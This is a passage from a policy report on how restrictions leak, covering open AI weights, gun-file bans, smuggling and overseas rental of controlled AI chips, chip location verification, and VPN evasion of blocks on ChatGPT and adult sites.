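No general licence requirement for weights seems to have replaced it. The nearest equivalent is the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but that concerned access to two hosted models, so it is a precedent for controlling particular companies more than for controlling files. The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, dated July 31, 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the government is withholding the seven-page document in a freedom of information lawsuit, so outsiders cannot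 check how the framework treats open weights.

American export controls also don't restrict weights coming into the country. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may send to listed companies. The list doesn't stop Americans from downloading what Zhipu publishes.

### Files for making guns

States have had more time to try restricting gun-making files than AI weights. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, a Texas company that let anyone download such files from its website. According to Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the company took the files down by the end of the month and then sold them by post on memory cards and USB drives. New Jersey's criminal ban followed that November and covered distribution by any means. In 2020 the company put the files back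 online, but with a screening procedure that excludes people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

A state law thus changed how a publisher in Texas treats customers in New Jersey, without Texas's help. This worked because the law applies wherever the sender is, and because Defense Distributed is a known company that penalties would hurt. The law would have much less effect on an anonymous account abroad. By February 2026, California was also pursuing several individual gun owners who lived thousands of miles away for hosting such files, according to the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026). Nobody has measured how many people in either state still get the files elsewhere.

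#### When computer code counts as speech

Krause's February 2026 opinion rejected Defense Distributed's free-speech claim and held that purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use falls outside the First Amendment. It requires courts to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why. The company's complaint didn't explain which of its files the law restricted, and it had declined a chance to add more facts.

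The judges never decided whether these particular files were speech, and a better complaint might have survived. Both sides have since described the result too broadly. Everytown Law says it confirms that the Constitution doesn't prevent states from restricting the files. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, writes that the judges found pure code unprotected because it isn't expressive.

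Courts have ruled differently on restrictions on publishing code. Two cases are close precedents for requiring a licence to publish weights, because they involved professors who wanted to publish encryption code and faced US export controls. In *Bernstein* (1999), a court found that encryption source code, the form that programmers read and write, was expressive because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion. In *Junger* (2000), another court went further and protected source code in general. But in *Corley* (2001), a third court upheld a ban on posting software that unlocked DVDs. It treated the code as speech but allowed the ban because it was aimed at what the software did.

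Model weights would be hard to classify under any of these tests. People can't read them the way programmers read source code, and most people download them to make a computer do something. But researchers also publish weights so that others can examine and build on their work. Under Krause's test, a university releasing a small research model might have a good claim to protection, while a company distributing a model purely as a working tool might not. Even if weights were speech, *Corley* suggests that a narrow law aimed at a dangerous function could survive.

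The latest ruling came in April 2026, when the appeals court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In their August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) ask whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only with further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but the Court ordered it to reply by October 26. Edwards notes that a single justice can request a response, so the order doesn't mean the Court will take the case.

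#### Kits and printers

In a 2022 federal rule, ATF extended the legal definition of a firearm to certain kits and unfinished parts that buyers can easily turn into working guns, so they required serial numbers and background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The rule covers physical objects, which a seller has to ship, but not gun design files.

The Court had decided only that the rule was consistent with the Gun Control Act. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, held that the rule violated the right to bear arms and was too vague, according to Reuters' *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). His injunction protects Defense Distributed and current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed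 plastic legally* (2026). People may therefore be able to avoid the challenged provisions by joining the foundation.

New York's governor signed a law in May 2026 that bans distributing gun design files, and bans possessing them with intent to make guns without a licence. The law also bars the sale of 3D printers that lack technology to block the printing of gun frames, except to buyers with gun-industry licences, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026). The required technology did not yet exist. Mir (2026), in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, calls the requirement surveillance and censorship and argues that it endangers artists, researchers and hobbyists with no connection to guns.

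The AI equivalent of the printer is the chip, which also has many legitimate uses. A device that blocks the printing of gun parts only has to recognise certain shapes, and even that may not work. A chip that blocked a forbidden model would have to recognise the model even after someone had fine-tuned and compressed it.

Lieb (2026) reports in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The increase shows that the problem grew while several states were restricting home-made guns. But the federal figures don't separate printed guns from those made with kits, so they don't show that the file bans failed.

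### What has limited the spread of weights

Holding weights back before release has the clearest effect, and the House report gives a rough measure of how long it lasts. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. By September, an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. Keeping the weights private therefore gained about five months for this one ability. The estimate comes from a company with a commercial interest in the comparison, though the House committee adds that a US government standards agency found Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks.

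Five months can be enough to fix many security flaws if the developer shares the model with defenders in the meantime, but most governments would want a much longer delay before help with biological weapons became publicly available. Developers in one country can't extend the delay on their own, because it ends when somebody elsewhere publishes an equivalent model.

Rules on commercial and government use come later in the chain, but they apply to organisations that authorities can find and punish. DoorDash's answers suggest that a large company could obey a ban fairly cheaply in most of its operations. Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. That is a reason to expect little from voluntary advice, but companies might still obey a legal ban with penalties. The bans on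 government devices are a weaker test of whether organisations would comply, since they mostly concern an app that employees could do without, and nobody has published compliance figures.

Most of the evidence on rules for hosting sites concerns publishers who cooperate. Defense Distributed screens out New Jersey, and Hugging Face enforced Meta's European exclusion on Meta's own pages. Both restrictions held at the official source, but Llama's did not hold for copies under other names. A court order against a large site would probably face the same problem, and it would mostly deter casual users.

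### The case for open release

A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running the model whatever its developer or the developer's government decides. This makes open weights hard to restrict, and it is also a large part of their value. By contrast, when the US government cut foreigners off from Mythos and Fable in June 2026, Anthropic's customers abroad had no way to keep using them. The House committee reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could deny Airbnb new versions of Qwen, but Airbnb could keep running the versions it already uses.

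Open weights also let an organisation keep sensitive data on its own machines, adapt a model to its work and study how it behaves. Outside researchers can look for faults that a provider might prefer not to publicise. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, weighed such benefits against the risks. It recommended monitoring the risks and building the ability to respond, without restricting open weights at that time.

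Leakage is another argument for openness. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing models that Chinese developers already match, users would switch to the Chinese versions and the supply would hardly fall. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes American companies as choosing between expensive proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The two committees are highly critical of Chinese open-weight models, but their proposed response includes publishing more American ones. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the inquiry political and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper is hardly neutral, but the point about cost matches the committees' findings.

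This argument works for models that add little to what people can already download. It is much weaker for a model well ahead of every open one, because publishing it would give everyone a new ability at once, including people who would spend a few thousand dollars to remove its safeguards. The developer could not reverse the release if it turned out to be a mistake, but if it waited, it could still publish later.

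## How controlled computing power is reached from abroad

A Chinese company that cannot legally import the best American chips can still use them, either by buying chips that smugglers have diverted through a permitted country or by renting time on chips that stay abroad. Diversion breaks US law, while renting was mostly lawful until November 2026 and some of it still is. Researchers have estimated how many chips smugglers moved, but their only evidence on renting comes from individual contracts.

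In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes how chips are usually diverted to China. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports them legally, then sends them on to China in lots of anywhere from a handful to 10,000. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so Chinese authorities have little reason to help stop the trade, whereas New York's police want to keep out guns from Virginia.

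Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), by December 2026 he was telling a Senate hearing that people do smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The remaining dispute is about how many are smuggled.

### How Epoch AI counted smuggled chips

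The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale*, which the research group Epoch AI published in April 2026. It puts the total that reached China through the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, so a newer B200 chip counts as more than two.

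Nobody can count the diverted chips directly, so Epoch AI made estimates from both the exporting and receiving ends of the trade. For the exporting end, it listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the computing power.

In the larger case, people who worked for the American manufacturer Supermicro were indicted over $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment states outright only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track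 after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a federal indictment alleges Megaspeed helped divert chips to China, and that the company has denied wrongdoing. The case of the Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in 2025 involved just 1,776 chips.

Epoch AI then lowers the total from this list because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Megaspeed, it allows for the possibility that none did. It next raises the total to account for undetected schemes. Its central assumption is that investigators and reporters have detected about a quarter of all diversion, so it multiplies the reduced total by roughly four. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

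The detection rate matters more than any other number in the calculation. Epoch AI's main text puts it between 10 percent, which would multiply the known cases by ten, and 80 percent, which would multiply them by only 1.25. A footnote gives the upper limit as 60 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI bases its figure partly on comparable rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), and argues that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

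Investigators may have found more than a quarter of the smuggling. If they have found only a quarter, the undiscovered smuggling is three times as large as everything on the list, which would mean either several more schemes on the scale of the Supermicro case or a very large number of small ones. Big schemes are harder to hide, so most of them may have already come to light. If so, the median estimate is too high.

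Epoch AI estimated the size of China's grey market. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. For that year Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Over the two years the estimate covers, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

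The published estimate averages simulated results from the two methods, with more weight on the first. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some chips that reporters saw on sale in China may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The range should therefore probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

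### Chips, computing power and dollars

Grunewald and Tim Fist had already estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), their report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000. They modelled two routes: shell companies buying small lots from resellers, and cloud companies set up as fronts placing large orders. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

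| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Chips | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Chips | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

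The figures of 140,000 and 660,000 can't be compared directly to measure growth in smuggling, because the first counts chips in one year and the second measures computing power over two. For 2024 alone, the two groups' estimates differ by only about 30,000 chips. On Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled because smugglers had moved on to newer models.

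The estimates are also less independent than their closeness suggests. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI's method for estimating the grey market also follows CNAS's. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

Trade records offer more independent evidence. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling would also explain why Malaysia's figure is the lower one, since someone diverting chips has much more reason to hide a shipment when it leaves Malaysia than when it arrives in China.

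At the price of the servers in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. This assumes that the whole gap consists of AI servers, but two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as different product categories or goods that pass through a third port. Still, Malaysia is only one route, so the records fit a total in the hundreds of thousands better than one in the tens of thousands.

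### From a smuggled share to a leakage rate

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power in China. Turning this import share into a leakage rate requires knowing how much China would have bought without the controls.

Nobody knows that number, but Epoch AI's other figures narrow it down. By the end of 2025, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a world total of around 22 million.

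| China's share of world computing power without controls | China's total without controls | Reduction in lawful supply | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 million | 1.0 million | 66% |
| 20% | 4.4 million | 3.2 million | 21% |
| 30% | 6.6 million | 5.4 million | 12% |

The first row is hard to believe. Epoch AI's import records suggest that China has had about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 despite the controls, and it would surely have had more without them. The second row's rate is close to the 18 to 25 percent that Knight's model implies for guns, but the match is partly a coincidence because the rate depends on the share chosen. With 1.6 million smuggled, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same row would give 50 percent. The calculation also attributes all smuggling to the controls and ignores the possibility that China would have made fewer chips of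 its own without them. Under most of these assumptions, leakage is well below 100 percent.

Resale prices in China also suggest that the controls make smuggling costly. Epoch AI notes that chips can resell there for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker sold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million, and another sold $180 million worth for $230 million. These markups are smaller than the trafficker's on Virginia guns in New York, where prices roughly tripled.

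Some evidence suggests that China did not have a severe shortage of AI chips, at least of those on offer in 2024. CNAS cites a Financial Times article from September of that year with the headline that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. A severe shortage would normally push rents up.

Smugglers' profits are large compared with the resources for stopping them. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made $140 million from just three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all US export controls.

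Buyers seem to switch between legal and smuggled chips when the rules change. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for sale in China, and it lifted the restriction in July. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips during those months. After that, demand on the grey market seemed to fall. But smuggling was already growing before April, and Epoch AI's model assumes that the largest sellers could handle more chips during the ban, so its figures can't show how much of that smuggling the ban caused.

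### Renting chips in Southeast Asia and Japan

The chips in a rented data centre never enter China, so none of the smuggling estimates include them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, collects the best-known cases:

- INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science.
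- Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips.
- Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Tencent's contract alone covers about 35,000 H100-equivalents, or a twentieth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. A few dozen contracts of that size would provide more computing power than all the smuggled chips. Whether that many exist is unknown. Tan reports that much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, but gives no total.

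Renting computing power is attractive because customers get an invoice and technical support, pay no smuggler's markup and, until late 2026, ran little legal risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls it "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. But some uses need hardware on the spot, and Tan gives the examples of autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions.

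### The November rule and the gap at home

The Commerce Department's rule of November 19, 2026 is the first serious attempt to limit such rentals. It applies based on where the customer is headquartered, so it covers, for example, a data centre in Japan that serves a Chinese company.

The rule applies once a data centre provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's rental was about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's was about 45 times.

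Sites that share work as a single system count together toward the threshold. A customer who wanted the equivalent of 20,000 H100s without crossing it would need more than 25 unconnected sites, which is a poor way to train one model. The threshold therefore looks low enough to cover large training projects, but smaller projects and running finished models can more easily stay below it.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on a cloud company that wants to keep buying Nvidia's newest chips, but it is weaker against one that has all the chips it needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example through import restrictions or a worse position in the US export control system.

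Two features of the rule will be hard to enforce. First, an exporter needs a licence only if it knows what the data centre will do with the chips, so enforcement depends heavily on how carefully companies check who owns their customers. Gun dealers face the same difficulty with straw purchasers. Second, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest, so a provider would have to know whether ByteDance was using its chips to recommend videos or to train a language model. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work.

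The licence requirement for five diversion-prone countries may shift the trade elsewhere, as Virginia's handgun limit probably did. Smugglers who can no longer use Malaysia may find another country to which chips can be exported without a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but only after somebody notices that the smuggling route has changed.

Data centres inside the United States are a separate gap in export controls. Installing American chips in Texas is not an export, even if a company in Shanghai rents them, so the Bureau has few ways to restrict this. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent chips in the United States, though much less is known about this than about renting in Southeast Asia.

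The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting the Commerce Department treat remote use of a controlled item much like an export. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the power would apply where such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The act would ban nothing until the department wrote rules. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, and does not appear to have voted on it. A 2024 version also passed the House and stalled in the Senate.

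Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress that would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, also has a provision on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

### Should rental stay open?

The main argument for closing the rental route is consistency. If the United States refuses to sell a company 15,000 chips because of what it might train on them, letting it rent the same chips makes little sense. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rental the "weakest link" in the export controls. Supporters also argue that Chinese developers use American hardware to catch up with American models and then compete with them. They also say a ban on rental would give Washington more leverage in negotiations over chip sales.

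The best argument for leaving rental open is that it is reversible. A provider can end a contract, but a seller can't take back a chip sold to China. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, a commentary published by CNAS, takes this side. Rental also keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. It may let US intelligence agencies see what those companies are working on, because surveillance law allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

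The intelligence argument applies poorly to most of the actual rentals. According to Tan, Chinese companies mostly rent in third countries, probably because they know that Washington can see more of what happens inside the United States. Japanese and Indonesian cloud companies do not have the same legal duty to share information as American ones. The argument applies better to American data centres, which the November rule does not restrict.

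Critics also point out that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one from scratch. That objection doesn't apply to Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s.

Retaliation is a more serious drawback. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons need. The truce that followed was for one year. On November 17, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

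Foreign data centre operators may also decide that American chips come with too many conditions. They would have to investigate their customers, turn some away and accept US authority over equipment in their own countries. Some could switch to Chinese chips. Few are available for now because China is short of AI chips itself, but the risk of operators switching will grow if Chinese production does.

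Tan also reports the view that the government can use cloud controls only once and should save them for an emergency. Events since November have mostly overtaken that argument. The practical question now is whether restricting rental pushes customers back towards smuggling. A company that loses its rental contract in Malaysia will be willing to pay more for a smuggled chip. Because rental and smuggling are substitutes, a rule that blocks one while the other is still easy will have a smaller effect than its own figures indicate.

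### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to catch diversion. In the leading method, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity. Because the signals cannot travel faster than light, the round-trip time sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the nearest trusted server is in Singapore. The server sends the chip a signal and receives a reply 6 milliseconds later. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal has covered at most 1,800 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 900 kilometres of Singapore. Mainland China is well over 1,500 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there.

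A chip can delay its reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so it can seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow reply could mean that the chip has moved or that the network is congested. Satellite positioning would be more exact, but its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

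The cost seems modest. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald worked, that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed, at about $25,000 a year each. The new servers would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most half a percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

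The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks on advanced chips that leave the country. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would let companies use data centre inspections, their own attestations or location signals. These differ greatly in strength. An attestation is a signed statement, like the one the man in Hammond signed when he bought the pistol. If the Commerce Department accepts attestations alone, the act will add little.

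The act is close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a third bill on chipmaking equipment. As of December 9, 2026, the House's final version of the defence bill included all three, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the bill within days.

#### Objections from Nvidia and others

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him the opposite in private. His account is the only evidence of this, because Nvidia never put it in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

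Nvidia's own conduct has since weakened the objection. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Software that works for those customers could presumably work for others, although monitoring cooperative customers is easier than catching someone who wants to cheat.

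A better argument is about timing, since the act as introduced gave the industry 180 days, while major changes to chip designs usually take two to three years. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether the design needs to change. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, says Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the necessary encryption key. By one estimate, the whole job would take six months.

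Nvidia also worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its chips. When Chinese authorities questioned the chips' security in 2025, the company replied that they contained no "kill switches" or hidden access. Checking a signal's delay requires neither a kill switch nor hidden access, and it reveals only a rough distance, not what the chip is computing. Customers may still be unconvinced, and if a foreign government regards every American chip as a tracking device, these technical details won't help Nvidia much in competing with Huawei.

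The method shows where a chip is but not who is using it, a limit that neither side says much about. The chips that INF Tech rented in Indonesia would have passed every test.

#### Compared with tracing a gun

Police can't trace a gun until they recover it, but a location check can find a problem while the chip is still in use. If 500 chips that a company bought for Malaysia stop responding to location checks, investigators can ask the buyer about them the same month. Police may not start tracing a gun until ten years after it was sold, when the dealer has closed and the buyer has moved.

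Regular checks would also produce better statistics than gun traces do. The number of chips sold is known, and the checks could show how many are in permitted places. The difference would set an upper limit on diversion without a guess about how much investigators had missed. Such a guess is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia made a similar comparison by hand for one company when it counted Megaspeed's chips.

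A missing chip may have been smuggled, but it may also have broken down, or its owner may have switched it off. Investigators would still need to visit the data centre, and the Bureau has limited staff for that. The checks also can't do much about the hundreds of thousands of chips probably already in China, since their owners have no reason to install the update.

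## How users reach AI services that are restricted where they live

A company that runs an AI model as a service knows more about its users than it could learn from a chip's location, because every request comes through an account. But to enforce a rule about where people may use the service, it has to work out where each customer actually is and, if the customer is a business, sometimes who owns it.

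Both governments and providers restrict where people can use AI services. Italy restricted ChatGPT and later DeepSeek, while Anthropic chooses not to sell its AI model Claude in China. Users get around both kinds of restriction in similar ways. Some mask their location, usually with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere. Some buy access from a reseller who holds accounts in a permitted country, and others switch to a rival service that ignores the rule.

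### What a provider can check

A website receives each visitor's network address, which usually indicates the country and often the state. Geoblocking relies on this address, so it costs the provider little and requires nothing from the user. But it doesn't stop anyone with a VPN, and it blocks honest customers who are travelling. Other checks are harder to fool but require users to reveal more.

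| Check | What the provider learns | What can defeat it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Apparent location | Masked location | Travellers and people who use VPNs for work or privacy may lose access |
| Payment details | Where a bank issued the card | Resold access | Migrants with a card from their old country may lose access |
| Identity document | Who opened the account | Resold access | Users have to hand over a passport or licence, which thieves could steal from the provider |
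| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | Resold access or a concealed owner | Staff of foreign-owned firms lose access, however harmless their work |
| Patterns of use | Whether an account behaves as if it were elsewhere | Resold access that mixes many customers' requests | The provider monitors everyone, and unusual habits look suspicious |

None of these checks affects a rival that doesn't carry them out.

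Even an accurate location check can shut out many honest users if few people are breaking the rule. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100,000 are in a restricted country. A check that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would lead the provider to close 90,000 accounts correctly and 99,000 by mistake. The provider can reduce the mistakes by asking for identity documents only when something else looks suspicious, but it will then miss users in the restricted country whose accounts look normal.

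### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority announced on March 31, 2023 that it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the block began the next day. The sudden start let economists compare Italians with people in countries where access had not changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Their main measure was whether, on a given day, a user published a "release", a finished version of a program for others to download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy, relative to the other two countries, on the first two working days of the block. That drop was about half the usual chance of 2.4 percent. The difference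 disappeared over the next three working days.

The study's abstract calls this a 50 percent fall in output, which is too strong. Three broader measures of activity, including total actions on GitHub, showed no significant change, nor did any measure for users who listed no organisation. The sample had about 960 Italian users with an organisation, so the main result means that about 12 fewer of them published a release each day.

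Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs of evasion by comparing Google searches about VPNs and the number of Tor users in Italy with those in other EU countries. Tor is a network that hides users' locations by relaying their traffic through several computers. On the first working day of the block, Italy's index of VPN searches was 52 points higher than they would have expected without the block. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Google scales the index to the searches within a country and period, so these points aren't percentages of all searches. Use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed, but use of Tor "bridges", which are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 10 percent.

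Their explanation is that Italian programmers lost two days finding a way around the block and then went back to using ChatGPT. This fits the timing, but so do other explanations. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout, so some programmers may have switched to it. Others may have managed without. A second estimate, from *Beyond Code* (2025), is that Italian users' productivity fell 8.7 percent in the first week. That study left out later weeks to limit the effect of VPN use on its results, and notes that the search data cover all Italian internet users, not just programmers.

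The Italian studies show that people began looking for ways around the block as soon as the working week started. They can't provide a leakage rate, because none of their figures measures how many people in Italy were using ChatGPT before and during the block.

The block may also have achieved its purpose even though some users got around it, much as South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek partly did. The authority had complained about how OpenAI handled personal data, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after changing what it told users about their data and how they could object. The authority didn't need to stop every user, as long as losing those it did stop mattered to OpenAI.

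### Age checks on adult websites

The best test of an online rule in individual US states is age verification for pornography sites. Louisiana began requiring adult websites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023, and many other states followed. Some large sites, including Pornhub, responded by blocking everyone in most of these states. Pornhub blocked visitors in Florida when the state's law took effect on January 1, 2025, and the digital-rights group EFF noted a jump in searches for VPNs there.

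In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang, Listyg and colleagues used Google data to compare states that passed such laws with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends. Three months after the laws took effect, searches had changed as follows:

- for the largest site that complied, down 51 percent
- for the largest site that did not comply, up 48 percent
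- for VPNs, up 24 percent

The percentages don't show that nearly all the lost use moved to the site that ignored the law, because each has a different starting point. If people had made 100 searches for the first site and 40 for the second, the changes would be a loss of 51 searches and a gain of 19. Searches are also an imperfect guide to behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge, according to Reason. Someone who has installed a VPN has no need to search for one again, and regular visitors to a website may never search for it.

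*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids most of these problems by using records of individuals' browsing. By then 25 states had such laws. For every 100 hours people spent on top adult sites before the restrictions, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, about 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that ignored the law and 10 stopped.

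These figures come closer to a measured leakage rate than any other evidence on online services in this report. Of the 50 hours that the blocking sites had supplied, 40 continued by another route, a leakage rate of 80 percent. Counting only VPN use, the rate is 60 percent. Both are far above the 18 to 25 percent that Knight's model implies for guns, and are consistent with the prediction that services leak more when distance doesn't make them harder to reach.

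Total use fell by just 10 percent, partly because of leakage and partly because half of that use was on sites that had never obeyed the law, which people could keep visiting without evading anything. A state with the same amount of evasion but better compliance by sites would have seen a larger effect.

The laws are meant to keep minors away from pornography, but these results don't separate minors from adults. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the laws probably deter adults too much for the protection they provide. On his assumptions, the laws would be constitutional only if they deterred more than 25 minors for every adult, but surveys suggest that minors use VPNs more than adults do. He found that searches for VPNs rose by 47 percent in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

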